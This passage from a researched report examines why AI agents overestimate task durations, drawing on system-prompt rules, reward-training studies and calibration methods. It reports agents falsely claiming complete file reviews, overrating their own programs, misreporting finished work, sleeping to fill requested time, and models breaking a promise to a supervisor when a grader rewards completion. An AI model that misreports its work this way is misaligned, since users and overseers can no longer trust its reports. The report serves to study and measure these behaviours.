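The result also depends on users being more pleased the earlier the agent finishes. If they only care whether it is on time, as the research on promises suggests, their pleasure stops growing at x = 1, and an accurate forecast earns the highest reward as long as b is greater than c.

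All of this assumes the model can predict its runtime. If it can't, ordinary caution can produce the same overestimate. Suppose a model's runtime should exceed its forecast only one time in ten, and about two thirds of its runtimes fall within a factor of 2.4 of the median. If the runtimes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the model should forecast three times the median. Anyone comparing its forecasts with its runtimes would see the same threefold overestimate that b = 3c produces.

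The two explanations predict different responses to uncertainty. For example, one job might always take 10 minutes, while another is equally likely to take 5 or 20. With b = 3c, the forecasts that earn the most reward on average are 30 minutes for the predictable job and 24 for the unpredictable one. Forecasts meant only to avoid being late would be 10 and 20.

### What nobody has measured

No published study seems to show that reward models or users prefer padded time estimates. No one has measured b or c either, so the idea that graders reward early finishes remains a guess.

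*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) comes fairly close to a survey of how people judge agents' time estimates. It varied how much time had passed before the user's last message and asked people whether the agent should look up fresh information or answer from what it already had, but it didn't ask about the agent's time estimates. Collecting at least five opinions on each example cost about $1,800, so cost is unlikely to be preventing a similar survey about time estimates. Testing reward models should be cheaper still, since researchers could attach different estimates to the same plan and compare the scores.

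### Habits that OpenAI rewarded by accident

There is good evidence that rewards can change what a model tells users in ways its developer didn't intend. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

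OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

This episode is probably the best precedent for the argument that training could reward padded estimates by accident. OpenAI wanted a product that users liked, and it ended up training a model to tell them what they wanted to hear. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and blamed a combination of changes, so the episode doesn't show how much effect the ratings had on their own.

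Ratings of this kind might even discourage padding. People can rate a chat reply as soon as they have read it, so a two-week estimate could earn a thumbs-down before the agent has had a chance to finish early and get credit for it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery, but it would also make early finishes more likely to count in the model's favor.

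OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how far a rewarded habit can spread. It investigates why OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. The reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality turned out to favour answers that mentioned these creatures. Those answers scored higher than other answers to the same problems in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

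The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As mentions of goblins increased during that personality's training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. Some answers containing goblins also ended up in the training data for GPT-5.5.

Long time estimates could spread in a similar way even if no grader rewarded finishing early. A reward for sounding like an experienced project manager might favour plans split into phases and weeks, because real project plans often look like that. The model could then start giving such timelines in ordinary coding sessions. This is speculation, but such a habit would be harder to spot than the goblins, because a timeline in weeks looks normal in a project plan.

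### Models that side with their grader

Training can also make a model more responsive to what it expects a grader to like. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed.

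The researchers then gave the models a coding job in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, even though they couldn't complete the job without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned about the grader from the documents. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a test that tempted models to falsify a report. In tests of harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use in code, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, though the increase was small or uncertain on some tasks. OpenAI had given these versions no safety training, so they aren't the o3 that customers used.

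A model with this tendency might pad its time estimates if it expected graders to like work that finishes early, even if no grader had ever rewarded padding. It could have picked up that expectation from advice in its training text to underpromise. But it could just as easily expect graders to reward accurate estimates, and the experiment didn't test time estimates.

### Favouring the company's own products

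Some users suspect a more general bias, in which models say whatever helps their makers. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured this for brands. It tested 14 models with prompts intended to provoke manipulative answers, and used three of those models to judge the results. One set of prompts tested for brand bias, which meant making the model's own company or products look better than they deserved or putting down competitors. On average, models showed brand bias in 29% of their answers to these prompts. The rate was 64% for GPT-4 and 63% for GPT-4o, compared with 22% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1% for Mistral 7B.

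Kran and colleagues' test measured only what the models wrote, so it can't establish their conclusion that companies explicitly designed some models to favour their own products. The prompts were also meant to bring out bad behaviour, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users get biased answers.

Newer models still favour their makers' AI assistants. *How Language Models Learn Taste* tested 102 models in autumn 2026 and found that Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an assistant, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But the bias didn't extend to other products. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than competitors' models did. A company that deliberately trained its models to promote what it sells would probably have included its other products.

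In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) suggest another source for the bias. They gave GPT-4o lists of positive and negative words and asked it to match each word with either "GPT" or "Claude". On ChatGPT's website, about 90% of its choices favoured GPT. Through OpenAI's API, where GPT-4o wasn't told what it was, 51% did, about the same as chance. Adding a line to the system prompt identifying it as ChatGPT raised this to 91%, and telling it that it was Claude lowered it to less than 1%. GPT-4o favoured whichever name it had been given, which could happen without OpenAI training it to prefer OpenAI.

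Parikh also found that training on preferences can change which brands a model recommends even when the data hardly mentions brands. In three open models, this training moved choices 11 to 24 percentage points towards the brands that most models recommend. Yet a search of the 260,000 pairs of answers used for OLMo 3 found only three recommendations of those brands among the preferred answers. GPT-4o had rated the training answers for another model, Tulu 3, and the training moved Tulu's choices 8 points towards brands that GPT-4o recommends. A tendency to give long timelines could perhaps pass from a judging model to the models it helps train in the same way, which might give several companies' models the same tendency without any of the companies choosing it.

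Favouritism towards the maker would more naturally make a model exaggerate its speed than pad its forecasts.

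## What have developers told their models to say about time?

Companies keep their training rewards private, but outsiders have copied many of their system prompts. A line in the system prompt would be the easiest way to make a model quote long times. In the copied prompts that mention time, Anthropic instead told Claude Code not to give timelines, and OpenAI told ChatGPT not to estimate how long its future work would take.

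### Claude Code's rule against timelines

The blog post *Claude Code System Prompt* reproduces the prompt as of December 9, 2025. Under the heading "Planning without timelines", Anthropic told Claude to give concrete steps without time estimates and "let users decide scheduling". Claude was never to suggest timelines such as "this will take 2-3 weeks", the kind of estimate that users complain about.

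Piebald, a company that makes software for working with AI agents, tracks these prompts from release to release. Its changelog first records the rule in version 2.0.43. A posted comparison, *Claude Code System Prompt for v2.0.14*, dates that earlier version to October 10, 2025, so Anthropic added the rule at some point in the following two months. The wording then changed several times:

| Date | Version | Instruction about time |
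|---|---|---|
| October 10, 2025 | 2.0.14 | None |
| Late 2025 | 2.0.43 | Plan without timelines |
| Late 2025 | 2.0.56 | Also leave time estimates out when presenting options or plans |
| February 20, 2026 | 2.1.50 | Never estimate how long tasks will take |
| Early 2026 | Not given | Avoid estimating how long tasks will take |
| Mid-April 2026 | 2.1.114 | No separate rule listed |
| June 22, 2026 | 2.1.186 | No separate rule listed |

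The February version, copied on the web page *Claude Code*, is the strictest. It covers both Claude's own work and projects that users are planning, so it would forbid a plan like Replit's, whether the ten weeks referred to the agent's time or a human developer's.

The February rule also bans short estimates, and its examples include "this is a quick fix" and "should be done in about 5 minutes". A company that only wanted to stop its agent from underestimating how long work will take could have banned these phrases and still allowed estimates of weeks.

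*Claude Code CLI System Prompt* has a softer version of the rule, with "avoid" in place of "never". The copy is undated, but it comes from a session with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and is probably slightly later than the February one. A few lines above the rule, Anthropic tells Claude that it often lets users complete ambitious tasks that would otherwise "take too long", and that it should leave users to judge whether a task is too large. Anthropic evidently didn't want Claude to talk customers out of big jobs, and a long time estimate tends to do that.

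*03 - Doing Tasks*, an undated analysis of Claude Code's source code, lists the rule among the basic instructions for all users, including Anthropic's own staff, who got extra instructions as well. *claude desktop*, a copy of the prompt for Anthropic's desktop app, has the rule too.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained why it added the rule. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) says that some of the prompt's other rules, about saving changes to code, read like responses to real incidents. Anthropic could also have added this rule because its users or employees had seen absurd timelines.

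### Does the rule still apply?

Claude Code's system prompt probably no longer has a separate rule about time estimates. Piebald's list divides the part of the prompt about doing tasks into short, titled pieces on subjects such as ambitious tasks and security. A mirror of the list, *claude code system prompts*, shows it as of version 2.1.114, which Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates to April 18, and none of those pieces is about time estimates. The same is true of Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), which covers the version of June 22 and lists more than 500 prompts and fragments. But these lists give only titles and brief descriptions, so a similar line could remain in a longer piece, such as the instructions for planning.

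Anthropic later made much larger cuts, removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, according to Thariq Shihipar in the company's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 24, 2026). Strict rules had prevented older models' worst mistakes, but they were wrong for some requests, and newer models could use their own judgement. For example, Anthropic replaced a rule against writing comments in code with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

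The July cuts probably didn't remove the ban on time estimates, since it had apparently gone by April and Shihipar doesn't mention time estimates. The reasoning behind those cuts could still explain the removal, because a complete ban is a blunt rule that applies even when a user has a good reason to want an estimate, such as needing to know whether a job will finish before lunch.

Anthropic reports that the July cuts caused no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Such tests normally score the code, so an agent could go back to estimating weeks for an afternoon's work without its score changing.

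When asked directly in the October experiments, Claude Fable 5.1, working in Claude Code, gave a number for 216 of 222 tasks. Either no ban applied, or a direct request overrode it. Its forecasts were typically 1.3 times too long, so if the ban has ended, that did not bring back estimates of weeks, at least in answer to that question. Nobody has measured whether they have returned in the plans Claude writes unprompted.

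### Why ChatGPT had a similar rule

OpenAI's prompt gives a different reason. *GPT-5 Thinking* reproduces a ChatGPT prompt dated August 23, 2025, in which OpenAI tells the model that it cannot work in the background and deliver something later. The model must therefore do the task in its current reply, and must never estimate how long its future work will take or tell a user to wait. A copy of the prompt for GPT-5.2 Thinking, dated March 2026, has almost the same wording and adds that a partial answer is much better than a promise to do the work later.

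A chat model like this runs only while it is producing a reply, then does nothing until the user sends another message. If it says "I'll have the report ready in two hours", no work will happen in those two hours. Some users have waited for such work, and it never arrived.

OpenAI's rule is weaker evidence about padding than Anthropic's because its purpose is to prevent the model from promising work it can't do. The rule would be just as necessary if the model's forecasts were accurate. It also applies only to the model's own future work, so ChatGPT could still tell a user that building an app takes a team ten weeks, and then impress the user by writing most of it in one reply.

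These prompts are also for ChatGPT, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's threefold overestimates came from Codex, a different product with its own instructions. Still, a model can underpromise on its speed only if it gives a time estimate before it starts, and OpenAI told the models in its best-known product not to give such estimates.

### How far to trust the copies

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat products. In April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison described it as the only major lab to do so. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, but the prompt is fairly easy to get because part of Claude Code runs on the user's computer.

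Zechner (2025), in *cchistory*, describes one way to obtain Claude Code's prompt, which Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers along with the user's message. He wrote a small program that intercepts these requests and saves them to a file. To compare versions, he downloads an old release, removes the check that stops outdated copies from running, sends the message "hello" and records the request. Piebald instead extracts the text directly from the compiled Claude Code program, usually within minutes of a release.

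Both methods take the words from Anthropic's own software, so an invented rule is very unlikely. But they can miss how the pieces fit together. Claude Code assembles its prompt when it starts, and Piebald notes that large parts depend on the user's settings and environment, so a rule can be in the program but absent from a particular session. For example, the December copy comes from a session in the code editor VS Code and doesn't include the extra rule about options and plans, though it may come from a release that predates that rule.

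Copies on other websites are less exact. The page with the February version mixes quotations with summaries, so the rule's existence is more certain than its exact wording. But the substance is the same in several separate copies, and Anthropic has indirectly confirmed that such copies can be accurate: the July post quotes an old instruction to "default to writing no comments", which also appears in *03 - Doing Tasks*.

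ChatGPT's prompt is harder to check because it stays on OpenAI's servers. Outsiders usually have to get the model to repeat it, and a model can leave out lines, summarise them or make them up. But copies made about six months apart, for two different models, ban time estimates in nearly identical words, which would be unlikely if a model had invented the ban.

Even an accurate copy of a prompt shows only what the company asked for. Zechner welcomed a rule against emojis in Claude Code's prompt, but found that it didn't always work. The blogger who complained about a 30-minute estimate for a 90-second task wrote in 2026, after Anthropic first banned timelines. Either Anthropic had removed the rule by then or Claude didn't follow it.

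### What the companies say in public

Both companies also publish general rules for how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, forbid the assistant from adopting goals of its own beyond those that follow from its instructions, with revenue and upselling for OpenAI among the examples. A model that padded its forecasts to make OpenAI's product more attractive would break that rule.

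Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution in training. In the January 2026 version, it asks Claude to be calibrated, meaning that Claude shouldn't express more or less confidence than it has. Claude breaks this rule if it expects a job to take ten minutes but says it expects an hour. It could still say that the job will probably take ten minutes but that the user should allow an hour, because that tells the user about the margin.

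Under the constitution, Claude should also take into account legal, financial or reputational harm that its behaviour could cause Anthropic. Beyond that, it should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. Anthropic also says it doesn't want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake.

These rules make deliberate padding riskier for a company, because a leaked instruction to quote long times would contradict its public statements. But the rules are poor evidence of how models behave. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. And the favouritism towards Claude that Parikh found in Anthropic's models is hard to reconcile with the rule that they give Anthropic no special weight.

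The Model Spec's rule about revenue also concerns the model's goals, not the company's. Even if someone at the company chose the training with sales in mind, a model could learn to give long time estimates without having any goal related to revenue. The honesty requirements are more relevant in that case, because they apply to an estimate regardless of why the model gives it.

### Would a company ban the estimates it wanted?

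A company that trained its model to quote long times would be unlikely to tell the same model never to mention them. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that Anthropic deliberately padded Claude's timelines at 20%. Suppose too that a company doing this would have a 5% chance of banning timelines in its main coding product, compared with 30% for a company that wasn't. After learning of the ban, that person should lower the chance of deliberate padding to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.24), or 4%. These inputs are guesses, but any reasonable ones would also lower the estimate.

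The ban is much less useful for telling the innocent explanations apart. Anthropic had the same reason to suppress long timelines whether Claude had copied human schedules or training had accidentally rewarded padding.

By the end of 2025, Anthropic had noticed Claude's overestimates and acted on them, which weakens the charge that it left them alone because they were good for business. It told Claude not to give time estimates, which takes one sentence in a prompt. Making the estimates accurate would have required giving Claude information about its own speed.

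Business may still have been part of the reason, since long estimates can put customers off, but that incentive works against padding.

System prompts don't show what training rewarded, so they can't rule out that Anthropic's training encouraged long timelines and a separate team wrote the rule to correct them. Anthropic later removed the rule, but this is weak evidence that it wanted the long timelines back. It went on to remove most of the prompt for its newest models, and a company that wanted long timelines would have had little reason to ban them in the first place.

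The rule also applied only in Anthropic's own products, so customers of other companies that build agents on Claude could still see long timelines from the same model. Replit's instructions apparently didn't prevent these timelines, since a user recommended adding a rule against time frames. A copy of Replit's prompt from that time would be better evidence about the original complaint than any version of Claude Code's.

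## Do models flatter their work during and after a task?

If a company had trained its model to underpromise, the habit should also affect what the model says once work has begun. The model would make cautious promises, admit to unfinished work and rate its results modestly, but in most tests so far, models have done the opposite.

### Work that was never running

In TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this*, an editor describes asking ChatGPT to turn nine photos of printed tables, with about 250 entries, into a spreadsheet. ChatGPT mentioned that Google Docs could read the images, but strongly recommended letting it do the job instead, and said its next message would contain a download link. An hour later, nothing had arrived. When the editor asked how much longer it would take, ChatGPT said about 2 to 3 hours.

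By the next day there was still no spreadsheet. ChatGPT then admitted that it can't work between replies, so the job had never been running. In the same reply, it wrongly said that the editor's question about timing had "paused the build".

Users of OpenAI's forum report similar cases. In the thread *Let me get working on that for you*, a user waited 20 minutes the first time before discovering that ChatGPT wasn't doing anything. In *ChatGPT can’t give me a timeframe properly*, a user asked for a study course, and ChatGPT estimated 30 to 45 seconds. Three hours later it still said it needed less than a minute, and after two days it had produced very little.

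All three users got less than ChatGPT had promised. The estimate of 30 to 45 seconds wasn't padded. The estimate of 2 to 3 hours may look padded, though it might be fair for a person typing out 250 entries, and a long estimate can only please a customer who eventually gets the work.

These three undated anecdotes don't show how often this happens. OpenAI evidently thought the problem worth addressing, because it instructed ChatGPT not to promise later work. TechRadar's editor blames an urge to be helpful. The model may also be copying people, who say "I'll have it ready in two hours" and then go away and do it.

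### Marks out of 100

In the August study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents to rate their own work. The agents had rebuilt programs for ProgramBench, which scores each attempt by the share of hidden tests it passes.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their own programs by an average of 20 points. The programs' actual scores averaged 65.1% and 60.5%, so the models typically gave themselves 80 or more. Their ratings had little connection with how well each program worked, and even failed attempts got high ratings.

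Among the newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work. It gave marks in the mid-90s to several programs that passed fewer than half of the tests. Opus 5 usually underrated its work by more than 10 points. For example, it gave 86% to two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

Opus 5 is the only model here that seems to undersell its work, but its real scores averaged 96.8%, so it could have overrated itself by only about 3 points on average. A model that gave itself 86% every time would underrate its good work and overrate its bad work. Both newer models recognised that their attempts to rebuild PHP, a programming language, had gone poorly, but each guessed a score of around 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

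The question also changed between the two pairs of models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to print a score "estimated from your own sense of effort" before they stopped, and a model could take that as asking how hard it had tried. Opus 5 and Sol finished first and then got a new message asking "How well did you do?", which a model might take as a hint that something was wrong. So Opus 5 may have rated itself lower than Opus 4.8 because of the new question, the new model or the higher scores. But the new question can't be enough on its own to make a model rate itself modestly, since Sol got it too and didn't.

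An agent can overrate its work in this way without any wish to impress, for the same reason programmers overrate their code. The tests it writes as it works probably cover the behaviour it thought of, while the hidden tests also cover behaviour it missed.

Models can misjudge their ideas as well as their code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding from a biology exercise that Mythos 5.2 overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

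### Claiming a complete review

An agent's claim to have read every file is a better test of its honesty than a claim about its score on hidden tests, because it can't see that score but its own log shows which files it opened. Tosato's team gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. The files for each job fit in every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The team also asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review.

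A file counted as read if one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's log. Even by this very lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything. In another 27.5% it didn't mention missing any files, and in the remaining 19.6% it admitted the gap.

The table gives results for seven of the models, one from each company in the study. The last three columns divide up the incomplete reviews.

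| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

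(Gemini refused three of the five jobs, so its figures come from 40 runs instead of 100.)

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read almost all of it, so the false claims didn't come only from agents that had nearly finished. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed more of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, 58.2% compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

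Some of the false claims may be honest mistakes. Many agents hand part of a job to subagents, which are copies of a model that they direct. Tosato's team cites Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims without checking them. But when the team banned subagents in a separate experiment, misleading reports remained common.

The rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The researchers designed the jobs to require tedious, thorough reading after finding that simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce false claims. They also tested the jobs mainly on Claude Opus while developing them, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse.

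### Checks that did happen

Agents can be much more reliable when checking is easy. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents on programming work that also required them to write tests. Claude Code and Codex ran the tests before sending their final message in all 288 steps the study could check. Across the whole study of more than 500 steps, it confirmed only 13 cases of overclaiming.

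Running a set of tests takes one command, while reading dozens of files takes many. Tosato's team suggests that this difference matters because the harder or duller a job is, the more work an agent can avoid by merely claiming to have done it.

When agents' reports are wrong, they tend to be wrong in the agent's favour. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents create or improve other agents, then compared their final reports with records of what they had done. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. There were no conflicts in the 21 reports where the agent admitted failure or partial completion. If confusion alone explained the errors, agents would sometimes also report failure when they had succeeded.

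One of the nine came from Sol, which reported that its final program produced the required output in both test cases. Sol had run earlier versions of the program but not the final one.

Many false reports are partly true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it studied overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong copy of the project, so they never reached the request they were meant for. In another, a plugin passed a 19-millisecond start-up test with a stand-in for the real software, and the agent took this as evidence that the plugin worked.

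Falsely reporting that a task is done could please a customer for a while, but underpromising depends on the customer being surprised by getting more than they expected, and a false report spoils that. Whoever discovers the mistake has to send the agent back to finish the task or do it themselves.

### Why a false report can score well in training

Training can encourage false reports more easily than padded forecasts, because the grader only has to accept a report as true to reward it. To reward a padded forecast, the grader would have to compare it with the runtime.

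Some evidence also suggests that this has happened. According to Tosato's team, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. That doesn't seem to have solved the problem permanently, because OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

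Tosato's team also proposes an explanation in which graders never make a mistake. If every training job is easy enough for the model to finish, its claims of success are always true. Training then can't distinguish a model that learns to do the work from one that learns to say it has done it. The difference appears only when a customer sets a job that the model tends to stop early. The study didn't test either explanation.

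Anthropic and OpenAI treat overclaiming as a fault. Anthropic measures how its models falsely claim completion and reports the results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" as misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for developers whose agent ends its turn before finishing the work.

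Companies' own figures can look much better than those from independent tests. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's card as showing that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews run by Tosato's team, Fable 5 falsely claimed to have read everything in 39% of all its runs. The tasks differ, so both figures could be right, but the improvement in code summaries didn't carry over to the file reviews.

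Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" because it more often followed instructions in system prompts to state things it knew were false. A company that builds a product on such a model might therefore find it easier to make the model inflate its time estimates.

### Remembering how long it took

A model biased toward seeming fast would understate how long it had worked, and one biased toward seeming diligent would overstate it. Garikaparthi asked models, right after they answered a question, how long the answer had taken. The models had no access to a clock. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for answers that took 8, GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for answers that took 19, and OLMo3, a small open model, estimated 30 seconds for answers that took 27. After agent jobs that ran for ten minutes, GPT-4o answered "30 seconds".

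These claims are all close to half a minute, although the work took from 8 seconds to ten minutes. They therefore made GPT-4o look slower than it was on short answers and about twenty times faster than it was on long jobs. One would expect this pattern from a stock answer, not from an attempt to seem either quick or hard-working.

Models do much better when they have evidence. Sol's typical miss on finished tasks was 1.07 when it could see the time clues in its session log, but more than 5 when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed them.

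The models also differed in how readily they guessed. When the clues were missing, Astra gave no number in 29 of its 46 first replies, and the researchers had to ask again for a best estimate. Fable 5.1 gave no number in 8, while Sol always gave one and was the least accurate.

Sol typically forecasts that a job will take three times as long as it does, but afterwards it reports the time almost exactly if it can look it up. A simple explanation is that Sol gives the right time when it has the information and otherwise guesses. If OpenAI had trained it to distort times in general, its reports should have been distorted too. Training could have affected only its forecasts, which are harder to check when Sol gives them, but that explanation is more complicated.

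### Sleeping until the time is up

In their main experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had each agent attempt each of the 222 tasks three times, with a different requested duration each time, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. They told the agent to work "for a full" 20 minutes, for example, and to complete the task as well as possible in that time. Agents could check a clock, and nothing stopped them from finishing early.

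Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested duration, compared with 39% for Sol and 4% for Fable 5.1. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to require. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long, while Astra worked 12.1 times as long.

Astra didn't always use the extra time productively. The researchers reviewed 158 of its runs and found that in 14 of them, after appearing to finish, it ran a command to wait until the time was up. In another 74 it re-checked earlier work. Among the 49 reviewed runs in which Astra finished an agent task on time, it waited in 14, re-checked its work in 24, and was still making progress in only 11.

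Other models did similar things. Sol slept in 3 of the 13 comparable runs. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one quiz question, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

Sleeping could be a show of effort. A user who asks for an hour's work and gets the result after an hour will probably assume the agent worked the whole time. The labor illusion might then make the result seem more valuable, although in the travel-website experiments people had to see the work being done for the effect to occur.

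But the agents may just have been following an instruction that didn't suit the task. An agent that has answered a multiple-choice question has little left to do, yet the instruction was to keep working for another 19 minutes. More time often didn't help on larger tasks either. For each of the three models, scores were the same at the longest requested duration as at the shortest on nearly two thirds of tasks, and better on only about a quarter.

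Obedience seems more likely, because the user asked for the duration and Astra ran the sleep command where anyone reading the log could find it. Still, an agent that only fills the requested time has ignored the request to work. An honest agent would stop early and explain why, or at least mention the wait in its final message. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave the question of whether agents tell users about such waits to future work. If Astra slept for 40 minutes and then described an hour of careful work, that would be a show of effort, whatever its reason for sleeping.

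Neither explanation suits a company that wants to underpromise. An agent asked to work for 20 minutes could easily look impressive by finishing in five, but Astra finished early in only 3% of its runs. Sleeping also uses hardly any tokens, so it wouldn't earn OpenAI much from customers who pay by the token.

### Could one sales strategy explain all of this?

Someone who suspects marketing could answer that long forecasts make the product look fast and inflated reports make it look good. Sol fits this description best because it has the largest bias factor of the three models in AgentTime, overrates its programs, and rarely reports that a review is incomplete.

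The two habits work against each other, though. Finishing early impresses a customer only if the work is really finished. If an agent forecasts two hours for a security review, returns after ten minutes and claims to have read every file, the long forecast gives the customer a reason to doubt the claim. A company that wanted to profit from early finishes would need its agent to report success especially reliably.

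These habits also differ between models. Opus 5 usually underrated its programs, yet it falsely claimed to have read everything in 59% of its incomplete reviews. Astra could have finished many tasks sooner than requested, but it waited. ChatGPT promised a spreadsheet it never delivered. Separate causes explain these behaviors better than a sales strategy does. Models guess at durations they can't observe, and training can reward them for sounding as if they have finished.

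## How can a developer measure whether time estimates are calibrated?

AI developers are better placed than anyone to check their models' time estimates, because they run the servers and can time as many jobs as they like. They can compare the estimates with timed runs, but careless choices, such as leaving out failed runs, can make unbiased estimates look biased or hide a real bias.

### A procedure

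1. Decide what the model should estimate. Agent minutes are the wall-clock time the agent spends working, human hours are the labour a particular kind of person would need, and calendar time runs until the user has the result. An agent that works for 20 minutes but waits two hours for permission halfway through takes 20 agent minutes and 2 hours 20 minutes of calendar time.
2. Pick the tasks before seeing any forecasts, preferably a random sample of real jobs, short and long.
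3. Fix the model, effort setting, harness, provider and speed tier, and write them down.
4. In a fresh session, describe the task and ask for a forecast. Do this several times and take the median answer.
5. In another fresh session, give the agent the task with no time limit or requested duration, and time it from outside.
6. Repeat the run, ideally at different times of day, and take the median runtime.
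7. Record how every run ended, including failures, refusals and early stops.

The question should name the quantity and avoid sample answers such as "30 seconds", which might influence the reply. For agent minutes, it could be: "How many minutes will you take to finish this task, working alone in this software? Give the time you are as likely to beat as to exceed." The team also needs a rule for odd replies. In October, Fable 5.1 forecast zero minutes for two tasks, which would break the formulas below because zero has no logarithm. Asking for seconds or setting a minimum would avoid the problem.

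Ofengenden and Andriushchenko timed the agent with a supervising program outside its workspace. The program started a timer when it delivered the task and stopped it when the session ended. The agent could look up the time but couldn't see or change the record. Garikaparthi also sent a warm-up request before each session, because the first request can be unusually slow.

A developer needs to run tasks more than once because the same agent can do the same job in very different ways. Bai and colleagues found that some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem. Running every task many times is expensive, but a reasonable compromise is to do so for only some of them. In *TokenCast*, a study of predicting agents' token use, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) ran most of their 144 programming tasks twice and 24 of them eight times for each model and harness. The 24 tasks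 show how much results vary by chance, and the larger group covers a wider variety of work.

Early stops can make an accurate forecast look too long. If an agent forecasts an hour and stops after ten minutes without finishing, its forecast is six times its runtime, though an hour might have been right for the whole job. A team should therefore report results for all runs and separately for successful ones. If it has to halt a job at a four-hour limit, it should record the runtime as "at least four hours". Dropping such runs would remove many of the cases in which the forecast was too short. The median runtime of several runs is still usable if fewer than half of them reach the limit.

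### Why the forecast needs its own session

An agent that forecasts 90 minutes might stretch or rush its work to match the forecast. GPT-6 Astra typically comes within a factor of 1.2 of the duration a user requests, so a duration stated in the conversation can strongly affect how long an agent works.

Forecasting also takes effort. When Bai and colleagues let agents inspect the code before predicting their token use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the job, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much. If an agent made its forecast and did the job in the same session, the forecast would inflate the job's measured usage, and the agent would start work having already read some of the files. Lin and colleagues kept estimates out of the working session to avoid mixing the two.

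No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of forecasting on runtime. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested runs with and without a forecast in the same session, but with different models. A developer could measure the effect by randomly assigning half of the runs to begin with a forecast and the rest to start work immediately. The result would matter for real products, where the forecast and the work usually share a session.

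### Bias factor, typical miss and slope

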